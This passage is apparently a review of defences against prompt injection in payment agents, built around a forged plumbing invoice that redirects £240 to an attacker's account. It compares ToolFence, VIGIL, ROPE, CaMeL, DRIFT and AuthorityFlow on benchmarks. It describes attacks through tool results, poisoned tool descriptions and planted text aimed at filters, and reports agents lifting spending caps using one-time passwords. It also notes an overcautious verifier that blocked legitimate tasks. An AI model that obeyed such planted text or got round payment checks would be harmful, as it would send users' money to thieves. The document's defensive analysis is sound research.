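ToolFence represents the state of the task as a guarded coloured Petri net, a diagram in which tokens carry data and move between places when certain conditions hold. Permission to make the payment is a token. Tool results are kept in a separate place, where they can supply a value for a derived binding but can never create a permission. An email containing account number 9020 therefore adds to the evidence but doesn't authorise a payment to that account.

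The monitor reserves one use of the capability before the call runs, so the agent can't make the same payment twice on one permission. If the payment succeeds, that use is consumed. If the software can verify that the payment did not happen, the use becomes available again. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved.

Suppose Harlow's email contains only a link to the invoice in a shared drive, and the blueprint does not include opening the drive. The monitor denies the call to open the drive and records a proposal for a new capability, which goes to a separate judge model. According to its instructions, the judge receives the request, the tool, the effect and the type of source for each argument, but not the proposed values, and it must refuse if the agent made up a sensitive value. The paper's main text instead describes a reviewer that receives the exact values, which could let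 the attacker's text reach the judge.

If the judge grants the capability, the agent has to propose the call again, and the monitor checks the actual values. ToolFence can also save the form of an approved capability, without its values, for use in later sessions. In one test, this cut judge calls from 1.8 to 0.9 per task.

### ToolFence's results

The table gives the results for Qwen3-max on four benchmarks, three of which go beyond text planted in ordinary data.

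| Benchmark | Type of attack | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, ToolFence | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text in tool results | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB | Text in tool results and stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Text spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

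No attack on AgentDojo succeeded with any of the four models tested, including the 85 attacks that reuse the task's own tools. A filter on tool names did noticeably worse against those 85 than against the other attacks. In AgentLAB, attackers spread their text over several records until a harmful action looked like a necessary step, and the judge sometimes granted permissions that were too broad.

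A test on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B removed each part in turn. Without the bindings, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the judge, it hardly changed (4.8%), but the agent completed only 35.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% for the full system. Having a model judge every call against the request, much as Task Shield does, allowed 7.0% of attacks to succeed and needed three times as many judge calls as the full system. In this test, fixed constraints were somewhat safer than a judge, though the difference of about two points is small.

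Another experiment directly measured what ToolFence lets through. It included 285 unauthorised calls. Of these, 113 came at the wrong stage of a task, 113 reused a spent permission and 31 used the wrong tool, which appears to leave 28 with a substituted value. ToolFence blocked 23 of those 28 and allowed five.

All five came from one banking task in which the request itself contained the attacker's account, described as belonging to the user's new landlord. The request is usually assumed to be safe, but a user could easily copy an account number from a forged email into it. The attacker's value would then be a stated value, and an exact check would enforce it.

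### Verifying before committing

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, let the agent explore possible actions before it commits to one. VIGIL first derives a sketch of the task and a set of constraints C from the request q. Another model rewrites tool descriptions and results to remove commands while keeping the facts. The agent then proposes several candidate actions in a hypothetical sandbox, where they have no effect. A candidate τ, described by structured metadata M, must pass two checks:

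**V(τ) = compliance(M, C) ∧ entailment(τ, q)**

The first check tests whether the action stays within the constraints, and the second tests whether it is a necessary step towards what the user asked for. A language model performs both checks. If the action fails, the agent goes back and tries another. This is useful for payments because the agent can drop a bad plan before any money moves.

The constraints can be coarse, though. In the paper's travel example, they limit the task to the travel domain and to payments to merchants, which rules out a transfer to a private person. Payments to accounts 4471 and 9020 are the same kind of transaction, so if the constraints for the Harlow payment did not include the account number, detecting the change would depend entirely on the second check. That check might miss it too, because paying 9020 looks just as necessary as paying 4471.

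Lin and colleagues focused on malicious tools, which are outside the threat model used here. Across 959 attacks using such tools, VIGIL reduced the success rate from 73.83% to 8.13% with Qwen3-max and from 58.92% to 11.99% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the five attack types make the agent use the attacker's argument values. With VIGIL in place, the type that puts this instruction in a tool's description still succeeded 16.09% of the time with Qwen3-max and 22.99% with Gemini, while the type that puts it in a false error message succeeded 3.33% and 2.67% of the time.

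VIGIL was less successful at helping the agent complete the user's tasks. With Qwen3-max, the agent completed the task and avoided the attack in 27.53% of attacked runs, up from 15.95% without a defence. Without an attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.59% to 74.49% with Qwen3-max and from 65.31% to 40.82% with Gemini. Lin and colleagues attribute the Gemini drop to an overcautious verifier. Removing the verifier raised the attack success rate with Qwen3-max to 45.05%, while removing the constraints raised it only to 15.33%, so most of VIGIL's protection comes from the judgment of the model used as the verifier.

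Lin and colleagues also ran 949 ordinary *AgentDojo* attacks. VIGIL let through fewer than 0.4% with either Qwen3-max or Gemini. DRIFT let through 14.12% with Qwen3-max and 10.22% with Gemini, far more than the 1.35% its developers measured with GPT-4o-mini. A result from one model may not hold for another, even on the same benchmark.

### Vague requests and wrong constraints

A request such as "Pay whatever is due this month" names no payee. Constraints that let the agent finish this task must leave the recipient open, so they would also allow a payment to 9020. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous requests can produce policies with more permissions than the task needs. In their test with human review, they assumed a reviewer who would never allow `send_money` without a limit on the recipient. That rule is safe, but someone still has to specify which recipients are allowed.

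Constraints fixed at the start also cannot cover goals that emerge from what the agent reads, as Lin and colleagues note about VIGIL. Li and colleagues tested DRIFT and six other defences on the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn. All seven performed poorly, and CaMeL completed none of the tasks.

Even a clear request can lead to the wrong constraint. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing policies by hand is error-prone. Using a model to write them saves work but can introduce other errors. Suppose the user types "Pay Harlow on 4471 from my account ending in 1188" and the model swaps the two numbers in the constraint. Both numbers appear in the request, so a check for invented values would miss the mistake. The user would notice this error because the software would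 block the correct payment every time, but a constraint that is too loose causes no visible problem until an attack.

The choice of model affects how often this happens. Progent's attack success rate on *AgentDojo* ranged from 1% to just under 5%, depending on which model wrote its policies. These rates measure wrong constraints only indirectly, because a wrong constraint on the recipient does no harm in a test whose attacks use a different tool.

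### Judges that read the attacker's text

The Harlow request alone does not give a judge enough information to check whether £240 is the right amount. Task Shield therefore gives its model the conversation history, with instructions to use it to fill in missing details and a warning that information from tools may not be trustworthy. For a recorded payment, the missing detail is the account number, and the history may include an email stating that it ends in 9020. The payment would then match the email. Agent-Sentry's judge has the same problem because its input includes excerpts from the outside text.

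ToolFence gives similar instructions to a judge that reviews individual calls. The judge receives up to 400 characters of the source text around a value and is told to allow the value if the excerpt shows that it comes from the source the user named. This helps when the attacker writes in a different email, but not when the attacker forges the invoice itself.

Attackers can also address these models directly. Li and colleagues used planted text to tell DRIFT's filter that there was nothing to remove. The overall attack success rate rose by only 0.7 percentage points, but in the banking tests it rose from 4.86% to 7.64%. Three attacks on Progent's policy updates had only a marginal effect, even though every expansion was approved during the test. Those attacks sought permission for extra tool calls. An attacker who wanted to change one recipient could instead aim for a narrower policy, and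 the solver would accept it without approval.

### Limits that the agent can change

A constraint protects the user only if the agent can't alter it. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine lifted users' spending caps when they could read one-time passwords sent to the user's email, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). An agent that pays invoices received by email may well have that access.

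The payee list has a similar weakness. An outsider can't edit it, but an agent with a tool for adding payees can. If a forged invoice leads the agent to save 9020 as Harlow's new account, a later lookup will return 9020 and the payment will satisfy the constraint. The bank could prevent this by locking the payee record before the agent reads any email, and by requiring the user to approve changes through a channel that the agent can't use.

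## What if the user told the agent to trust the corrupted source?

Suppose the user has just hired Harlow Plumbing and types "Pay Harlow's October invoice, to the account on the invoice". The user has never paid Harlow, the bank has no saved payee for the firm, and the agent can find an account number only on the invoice. An attacker replaces the invoice with a copy that contains no commands and differs only in the account number. The agent follows the user's instruction and sends £240 to the account on the altered invoice, which ends in 9020.

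### One forged invoice, four approaches

Each of the four approaches gives the same answer whether account 9020 belongs to a thief or really is Harlow's.

| Approach | What it checks | Answer in both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing the source | Did an entitled source supply the number? | Yes, the user named the invoice |
| Data-flow tracking | Does an untrusted value reach the recipient argument? | Yes, unless the user has endorsed the invoice |
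| Unusual values | Is this account new to the user? | Yes, because Harlow is a new supplier |
| Comparison with the request | Does the recipient match the account on the invoice? | Yes |

AuthorityFlow blocked the payment to account 9020 in the recorded version because the email had no authority over account numbers. If the user tells the agent to trust the invoice, AuthorityFlow has to give the invoice that authority, or the agent can't pay Harlow. A data-flow policy can still block the theft, but only by blocking payments to every new supplier whose details arrive by email.

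Scanning the invoice for suspicious wording doesn't help either. As *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out, a scanner can't determine from the text alone that a plain statement is false.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence in which a language model reads the user's request and sets a rule for which sources may supply each sensitive argument. Ordinary software then checks that the proposed value appears in one of those sources. In one test without an attack, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it according to the instructions on the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because the payee's account number appeared only on the bill, where an attacker could have written it.

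The same thing happened in 83 of 411 runs without an attack (about 20%). By contrast, seven attacks succeeded because ROPE's rules did not restrict where the delegated value could come from. Ma and colleagues conclude that an origin check cannot separate a legitimate value from an injected one when both have the same origin.

### Why a detector with only this evidence does no better than chance

Imagine two situations. In one, the account ending in 9020 really is Harlow's, and in the other it belongs to a thief. The request, the invoice, the history of calls and the pending payment are identical, down to the last digit. Call this evidence o, and let p be the probability that a detector allows the payment when it sees o. The detector has only one p, because it can't tell which situation it is in. Therefore:

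**P(theft goes through) + P(honest payment blocked) = p + (1 − p) = 1**

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, prove that for any agent that acts on claims it cannot verify, at least one of the two error rates must be 50% or more. A detector that always gives the same answer to the same evidence gets one of the two situations wrong every time.

The earlier bound on detectors leads to the same conclusion. The distance between the two distributions is zero, so the detection rate can't exceed the false-alarm rate. Using a more capable model or running all four approaches together wouldn't change that, because neither adds anything to o.

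The theorem applies only where such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that every deployment contains one. That depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control. If a trusted verifier correctly told the agent whether the payment was appropriate, the agent would see different evidence in the two situations, and the theorem would no longer apply to that pair. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect indistinguishable pairs to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but they do not prove this.

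Genuine and forged invoices may also differ on average. For example, thieves might ask for larger sums, which would raise the distance a little above zero. But a thief can remove that clue by copying a genuine invoice and changing only the account number.

### Clues that an imperfect forgery leaves

Many attackers can't replace the whole invoice. If they can only add text to it, Harlow's real account number stays on the page, and a detector that lists every account number on the invoice could stop the payment when it finds two. If the genuine invoice also reaches the mailbox, the agent will find two October invoices with different account numbers. Either conflict is a good reason to ask the user, although some honest firms print two accounts on a bill.

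When a request names a source, ROPE also uses the sender's identity. A mail service can authenticate the address a message came from, and an attacker can't change that record by writing a different name in the message. In one test, a user asked the agent to summarise a document that Lily had shared by email and send her the summary. ROPE accepted Lily's address because it came from her authenticated message. DRIFT wrote its checklist before the agent opened any mail, guessed the wrong address for Lily, and then refused the correct one.

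Sender checks let protected agents complete a good deal of delegated work. On the AgentDyn tasks that left a parameter open, agents protected by ROPE completed 44.2% when there was no attack, averaged over four models. Agents protected by DRIFT, the best of the other defences with low attack success rates, completed 24.2%. Only 0.6% of attacks on these tasks succeeded against ROPE.

In the Harlow case, a sender check would stop a forgery sent from a stranger's address if the detector knew Harlow's real address. A new customer may have no record of that address except the email that carries the invoice. The check also fails if the thief has broken into Harlow's mailbox, a case that Ma and colleagues exclude by assuming that a verified sender really wrote the message. ROPE treats all of a file or web page as untrusted unless it can trace the whole thing to an authenticated identity, even when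 the user names that file.

An imperfect clue can still be useful. Suppose a detector flags every invoice that fails the sender check, catching 70% of forged invoices with a false-alarm rate of 4% on genuine ones. The check then raises the distance between the distributions from 0 to 0.66.

### How common such tasks are

Wang, Li and colleagues surveyed 41 defences from papers found up to October 2025 and classified them by the tasks an agent can still do under them. Based on each defence's design, they judged that 34 cannot support context-dependent tasks, where the agent's next step properly depends on something it reads. These defences treat the user's prompt as the only authority, even when the user has told the agent in that prompt to rely on another source. The count covers more than delegated values, because in some context-dependent tasks the agent must instead choose a tool based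 on what a file contains.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested how defences perform when such tasks are the norm. By their count, only 6 of *AgentDojo*'s 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes, while all 60 of AgentDyn's do. Each AgentDyn task also includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in *AgentDojo*. Pairing them with attacker goals gives 560 attack cases. The table shows some of the results, with GPT-4o as the agent except in the last row.

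| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| PromptGuard2 (injection classifier) | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| ProtectAI (injection classifier) | 0% | 0.9% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B (a model trained to resist injection) | 55.0% | 9.0% |

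With GPT-4o, every defence that kept the attack success rate below 5% also stopped the agent from completing at least two-fifths of the tasks it could otherwise complete. CaMeL's perfect security score means little, because an agent that completes no tasks can't carry out an attack either. Meta SecAlign best balanced security and utility, though it runs on its own model and still let through about one attack in eleven. Li and colleagues deliberately featured older models in these comparisons, since newer ones were probably trained on the standard attack wording. The attack success rates therefore don't describe current agents, but the loss of utility comes largely from the design of the defences.

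The agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which the benchmark counted as a failure, so Li and colleagues instructed them to complete every task without asking. That makes sense for an automated test, but it also removes a chance for someone to notice a wrong account number.

By Ma and colleagues' count, 30 of AgentDyn's 60 requests name the action but leave a parameter to a source that the user points to, as do 26 of the 57 *AgentDojo* requests they used. The share varies by application, with 9 of 16 in the banking tasks and 3 of 20 in the shopping tasks. These figures are upper estimates for delegated values, because some of the sources may be records that an attacker can't edit.

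Sequeira and colleagues make a stronger claim about the same two benchmarks, that every request leaves the sensitive arguments entirely to an untrusted source, as in "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill". This is an exaggeration, since Ma and colleagues found 47 requests that name the action and all its parameters. Sequeira and colleagues also consider such requests unrealistic, because they expect a real user to type at least one sensitive detail, such as the account number. *AutoDojo* took the opposite view, that people usually leave the details to the agent. Only records of real requests could settle the disagreement, and the answer probably differs between a household paying its plumber and a company processing hundreds of invoices.

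### A second record and the bank's name check

The user can check the invoice's account number against any record of Harlow's account that the attacker does not control. A signed contract might state the account number, or the user could call Harlow on a phone number found somewhere other than the invoice. If the agent can read the contract but not change it, software can make the comparison, and the delegated value becomes a recorded one. A website whose address appears only on the forged invoice is not a safe check, because it may also belong to the attacker.

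Banks hold another independent record, the name on each account. The largest UK banks began offering a check called Confirmation of Payee in 2020. EU Regulation 2024/886 has required euro-area banks to offer a similar check, verification of payee, since October 2025. Before the user authorises a transfer, the bank compares the payee's name with the name on the receiving account and reports a match, a close match or no match. The user can still go ahead after a warning.

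If account 9020 belongs to J. Smith, the bank would find no match for "Harlow Plumbing". The invoice can't change that result, because the receiving bank holds the account holder's name. But the thief may be able to change the name the bank is asked to check. If the forged invoice asks for payment to "JS Billing Services, on behalf of Harlow" and the agent enters that name, an account in that name will match. The software that prepares the payment should therefore take the name from the user's request.

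A thief who opens an account under a name like Harlow's will also pass the check. An honest first payment, meanwhile, can trigger a warning, because a sole trader may do business as Harlow Plumbing but bank as Daniel Harlow. If the warning goes to an agent that has just read "our bank may display a different name" on the invoice, the agent could dismiss it. A rule in the bank's software could instead hold the payment until the user responds.

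### Confirmations that show the exact values

A confirmation is useful only if it describes the payment accurately. In the attacks by Choi and colleagues, Claude in Chrome asked permission to click without identifying the button. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes an approval card that shows the recipient, the amount and the destination site. Software reads these details directly from the web form that the agent is about to submit, so neither the model's summary nor a misleading button label can alter them.

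This would help a user who had typed 4471 and then saw 9020 on the card, or one who remembered Harlow's usual account. But a first-time customer can only compare the card with the invoice, and both show 9020.

EU law contains a similar idea for payments. Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 sets out a requirement known as dynamic linking, which applies when a payer authenticates a remote electronic payment:

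1. The bank makes the payer aware of the amount and the payee.
2. The authentication produces a code specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only for the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

If malicious software changes 4471 to 9020 after the user has approved the payment, the code no longer works. The rule doesn't protect the user if the account was already wrong when they approved it, because the code is then valid for a payment to the thief's account.

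The law firm Freshfields (2026) points out that strong customer authentication traditionally relies on a human to enter a PIN, give a biometric or respond to a notification, and that none of the current rules explicitly provide for authentication started by a non-human, such as an agent. One solution it suggests is to give the agent a token, limited in time and scope, as proof that the user authenticated earlier. If the scope were "invoices under £500", the user might never see the account number.

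It is also unclear how carefully people would read these screens. According to Wang, Li and colleagues, 10 of the 41 defences rely on users to express their intent through a specific action, such as writing a policy or granting permission. They list users' willingness and ability to do this as an unsolved problem. More prompts may not help, because someone who approves twenty genuine invoices a day has little reason to check the next one closely.

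### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, records what the user has authorised in a chain of signed digital mandates, which can limit the payee, the currency and the amount. Altering a mandate invalidates its signature, so a forged email can't change these limits.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested whether an attacker could get around such limits, and AP2's constraint layer rejected every such attack it ran. AP2 matches allowed payees by their identifier, so a misleading display name cannot redirect a payment. The study found two weaknesses in how developers might use the protocol. First, the sample approval card shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, but the signature covers the identifier, so two different payees can look the same to the user. Second, a spending budget limits the total only if the developer's software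 keeps a running sum. Otherwise, two payments that are each below the budget can both pass, even if together they exceed it.

A mandate protects the Harlow payment only if its payee identifier comes from somewhere other than the invoice. The payment to 9020 fails if the user signs a mandate for Harlow's known identifier. But if software fills in the mandate from the forged invoice, the signature prevents any later correction of the thief's account number. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) states more generally that AP2 and similar mechanisms authenticate parties or bind records together but do not inspect the content that a merchant provides.

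*CONTINUITY* (2026) applies signatures to single arguments. Useful tasks often need outside values, such as the amount on an invoice, so an issuer signs a "release" that lets one exact value from one source fill one argument of one tool. The release is also limited to the task and person it was issued for, and it expires. An agent with a release for £240 can't use it to pay £420, even if both amounts would satisfy the rule for issuing releases. Here too, if the source already contained a false value when the issuer signed, the release carries that value.

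The table shows how each check would treat the forged Harlow invoice. It assumes that the thief's account is not in Harlow's name.

| Check | User approves without reading | User compares the details with the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Software compares the account with an independent record | Stopped | Stopped |
| Bank's name check, as a warning | Paid | Stopped if the user heeds the warning |
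| Bank's name check, with a mismatch blocking the payment | Stopped | Stopped |
| Confirmation with the exact values | Paid | Paid |
| Authentication code tied to amount and payee | Paid | Paid |
| Mandate with Harlow's independently known identifier | Stopped | Stopped |
| Mandate with only a spending limit | Paid, up to the limit | Paid, up to the limit |

Reading carefully helps only when the screen shows something that is not on the invoice, such as the account holder's real name.

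### Who bears the loss

Some forged invoices will get through, so the rules on refunds matter. Arzu Abbasova considers a very similar case in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* (December 2026), a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI. A microbusiness lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays. The owner has not clicked a malicious link or approved that particular payment.

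UK rules offer two ways to get the money back, and neither clearly applies:

- **Unauthorised payments:** Banks promptly refund payments that the payer did not agree to, as defined in the Payment Services Regulations 2017. But a payer can consent in advance, so the bank can argue that the owner did so by giving the agent authority to settle invoices.
- **Authorised push payment fraud:** Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and microenterprises that a fraudster tricks into sending money. The rules define this as manipulating, deceiving or persuading "a consumer", and they do not explain how that applies when the fraudster manipulates software instead.

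Abbasova distinguishes between letting an agent pay known suppliers, using bank details that someone has already checked, and letting it decide whom to pay. This is close to the distinction between recorded and delegated values. An owner who allowed payments only to saved accounts would have a good argument that a payment to 9020 went beyond that consent. An owner who told the agent to use whatever account was on the invoice would have a weaker argument, especially if the forgery contained no hidden instructions and the agent did what the owner asked.

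The law firm Pinsent Masons finds no clear answer to whether the user, the AI developer, the payment provider or the merchant is liable. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) warns that, without reform, users and payment providers will tend to bear the burden, because strict liability (liability without proof of fault) often does not cover AI developers. Better records could at least clarify what the user agreed to. For example, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent produces a proof of what the user authorised. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, this helps to resolve disputes but does not prevent the payment.

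Asking the owner to confirm the payment could change the legal position even if it failed to stop the theft. An owner who read the forged invoice and approved the transfer would find it hard to argue that the payment was unauthorised. But because the fraudster would then have deceived a person as well as a program, the case would probably fit the definition of authorised push payment fraud better.

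## How do the approaches compare on the same attacks?

Developers usually test a defence on attacks they chose themselves, so a low attack success rate may only mean that the attacks were easy. *FactAuthBench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) tests eight defences against the same argument-only attacks. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, CaMeL let through the fewest attacks (0.69%), but its agent completed less than half of its tasks when there was no attack. AuthorityFlow let through 9.03% of attacks, and its agent completed 82.64% of its tasks when there was no attack. However, the benchmark is small, and the same team also built AuthorityFlow.

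### The paired cases

Each of the benchmark's 144 pairs consists of two runs of the same user task in AgentDojo's bank, Slack, travel or office application, one clean and one with added content that an attacker controls. An attack succeeds only if the agent executes a call with the attacker's value. Corrupted calls that a defence blocks and wrong values that the agent came up with itself don't count.

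It is unclear how many of the cases have a protected record containing the right value. The threat model puts such records out of the attacker's reach, and the paper's opening example includes an unchanged payee record, but Wang, Ma and colleagues do not state that every case has one. They also do not state how many values are stated, recorded or delegated. With the repair step described below, a GPT-4o agent completed 87 of the 144 attacked tasks, so in at least 87 cases the agent could still find a correct value. That value could have come from the user's request, an untampered message or a protected record.

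*FactAuthBench*'s definition of an attack also excludes the forged Harlow invoice. It counts a value as poisoned only if the source had no authority to set it, and the user gave the invoice that authority. The benchmark could still include easier cases, in which the user delegates the account number to one source and the false number appears in another message. A good score is therefore not evidence that a defence can detect a forgery of the source the user named.

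### Results for two models

Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's original task. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Attack success: Qwen | Attack success: GPT-4o | Benign utility: Qwen | Benign utility: GPT-4o | Utility under attack: Qwen | Utility under attack: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06 | 57.64 | 90.28 | 81.94 | 3.47 | 27.78 |
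| MELON | 79.17 | 43.06 | 86.81 | 79.17 | 2.78 | 25.00 |
| AttriGuard | 73.61 | 46.53 | 86.11 | 76.39 | 14.58 | 34.03 |
| Sandwiching | 72.22 | 52.08 | 91.67 | 83.33 | 20.83 | 34.72 |
| Spotlighting | 69.44 | 59.72 | 92.36 | 84.72 | 25.69 | 30.56 |
| IPIGuard | 47.92 | 67.36 | 70.83 | 81.94 | 16.67 | 20.14 |
| DRIFT | 39.58 | 37.50 | 86.11 | 79.86 | 44.44 | 36.81 |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03 | 5.56 | 82.64 | 73.61 | 27.08 | 20.83 |
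| AuthorityFlow with repair | 9.03 | 5.56 | 84.72 | 75.00 | 58.33 | 60.42 |
| CaMeL with policies | 0.69 | 2.08 | 43.75 | 39.58 | 29.17 | 26.39 |

Only CaMeL and AuthorityFlow have single-digit attack success rates. Both check whether each argument's value comes from a source that is allowed to set it, CaMeL with data-flow labels and AuthorityFlow with permissions that it works out for each request. The other defences rely on weaker evidence. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result and Spotlighting marks the results as data, so both leave the decision to the agent's own model. MELON and AttriGuard re-run the agent to find text that steers it, so they may miss a false fact that doesn't. IPIGuard fixes a graph of tool calls, and DRIFT checks calls against a plan and a list of expected values.

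Without a defence, attacks succeeded at very different rates on Qwen and GPT-4o, so each defended rate needs comparing with the undefended rate for the same model. With DRIFT, the attack success rates on the two models were almost equal, but DRIFT had cut the rate by more than half on Qwen and by only about a third on GPT-4o. On GPT-4o, more attacks succeeded with IPIGuard than with no defence.

The choice of rule probably explains much of the difference in benign utility between CaMeL and AuthorityFlow. CaMeL applies the same policies to every request. When Wang, Ma and colleagues gave AuthorityFlow fixed trust levels too, in a test of its parts, the difference shrank by more than half.

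### Blocking the theft without paying the bill

On Qwen, AuthorityFlow let the attacker's value through in 13 attacked runs, and the agent completed the user's task in 39. Assuming that no run had both outcomes, the other 92 had neither. In the Harlow case, this would mean that neither the thief nor the plumber gets paid. CaMeL had 101 runs with neither outcome, and DRIFT had only 23. DRIFT completed more attacked tasks than AuthorityFlow without repair, even though it let through more than four times as many attacks.

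A check placed between the agent and its tools can block a wrong call, but it cannot make the right one. Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this limit in *SudoBench*, using 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request but differ in one fact about authorisation, such as whether a verified colleague wrote a memo, so the agent must carry out the request in one and refuse it in the other. Given the relevant facts, ten models handled both scenarios correctly in 49% of pairs on average. A check that blocked every unauthorised call would have raised that average only to 63%, because the models also failed to carry out many authorised requests.

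*FactAuthBench*'s repair step, called purification, tries to supply the missing call. It uses AuthorityFlow's findings to propose a new value, which must pass the same verification before the call runs. In the recorded version of the Harlow payment, it could replace 9020 with 4471 from the payee list. Utility under attack rose from 27.08% to 58.33% on Qwen and from 20.83% to 60.42% on GPT-4o, while attack success did not change.

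The step can only restore a value that still exists somewhere. In 47 of the Qwen runs, there was neither a theft nor a completed task. Wang, Ma and colleagues did not add this step to the other defences, so comparing 58.33% with DRIFT's 44.44% is unfair to DRIFT. A bank might also prefer to show the customer a repaired account number before sending the payment, but the test did not measure this.

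### How much 144 cases can show

A 95% Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate behind a small sample. If an attack succeeds in k of n cases, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the interval is:

**(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)**

The 95% Wilson interval for AuthorityFlow on Qwen, with 13 successes in 144 cases, is about 5.4% to 14.8%. For CaMeL, with one success, it is 0.1% to 3.8%.

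These intervals don't overlap, but the defences faced the same cases, so a paired comparison is more appropriate. McNemar's test uses only the cases in which two defences had different outcomes. Wang, Ma and colleagues give totals instead of case-by-case results, but the totals limit the possible splits enough to run the test. On Qwen, the cases that only one of the two defences stopped must split either 12–0 or 13–1 in CaMeL's favour. If each of these cases were equally likely to favour either defence, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 0.2% of the time. On GPT-4o, AuthorityFlow let through eight attacks and CaMeL three, so the split could be anywhere from 5–0 to 8–3. Splits at least that uneven would occur by chance 6% to 23% of the time. CaMeL's lead in security is therefore well supported on Qwen but could be chance on GPT-4o.

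*SudoBench*'s scoring method is also useful here, because a defence that blocks everything scores zero. Under this method, a *FactAuthBench* pair would count only if the agent completed the clean task and kept the attacker's value out of the attacked run. The totals give only a range for this score.

| Defence on Qwen | Attack success, 95% interval | Share of pairs with both halves right |
|---|---|---|
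| None | 87.7% to 96.2% | 0% to 6.9% |
| MELON | 71.8% to 85.0% | 7.6% to 20.8% |
| AttriGuard | 65.9% to 80.1% | 12.5% to 26.4% |
| DRIFT | 32.0% to 47.7% | 46.5% to 60.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.1% to 3.8% | 43.1% to 43.8% |
| AuthorityFlow | 5.4% to 14.8% | 73.6% to 82.6% |

AuthorityFlow does much better on this score, and even DRIFT does better than CaMeL. But the score counts a stolen payment and an unfinished task as equally bad, while most banks would consider the stolen payment worse.

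All of these ranges are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if the cases were independent, but AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks, so if the 144 pairs draw on those tasks, some pairs share one. Wang, Ma and colleagues also report no repeated runs, although a model can respond differently to the same attack. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried attacks with five different goals 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% over repeated attempts. The repeated-attempt rate is more relevant to a thief who can send another invoice next month.

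### A similar test by another group

*FactAuthBench* defines an attack as a value from a source without authority, which is what AuthorityFlow checks for. This doesn't invalidate the result, but the rival defences ran with official or default settings on a test designed around AuthorityFlow's approach.

*Beyond Instruction Override*, by Amazon researchers who were not promoting a defence of their own, has 90 cases in three settings: a company's office, a software project and an online marketplace. In one case, a buyer's evidence in a dispute contains an inflated refund amount, while the platform's order record has the correct one. The attack corrupts a structured argument, such as an amount, in 52 cases and free text, such as an email body, in the other 38. The user's request always settles the targeted decision or names the source that does, so this test also leaves out forged delegated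 sources.

The table gives averages over five models.

| Defence | Benign task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 17.0% |
| Progent | 74.9% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 88.9% | 7.0% |
| CaMeL | 13.3% | 1.3% |

CaMeL again has the lowest attack success and by far the lowest utility, and DRIFT falls between CaMeL and no defence. Without a defence, attacks succeed much less often than in *FactAuthBench*, perhaps because the requests make clear which source is authoritative, though the models and attacks also differ. This comparison didn't include AuthorityFlow, so it can't confirm AuthorityFlow's results.

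The Amazon researchers also recorded where each attack failed, which helps to explain DRIFT's score. In the runs they examined, DRIFT's plan and checklist blocked only 3 of 57 corrupted calls, and Progent's rules blocked 8 of 116. Nearly all of DRIFT's protection came from the component that deletes suspicious text before the agent reads it. When that component was used alone, 6.6% of attacks succeeded. It completely removed 78% to 85% of attacks that directly demanded an outcome, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a displayed value. If the same is true in *FactAuthBench*, DRIFT's 39.58% would get worse if more of the benchmark's attacks were plain false facts.

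CaMeL's utility loss varies widely between tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL on the full AgentDojo set in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 of 97 clean tasks (29.9%). Of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested in *AutoDojo*, CaMeL reduced utility the most on four of five models. Some of this loss comes from missing documentation. CaMeL's planner has to write a program that handles each tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that AgentDojo's default tool descriptions omit the output format, and reports that CaMeL needed those formats to reach reasonable utility. Wang, Ma and colleagues do not mention whether they added them, and the 43.75% might be higher with better descriptions.

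### What a sound test would need

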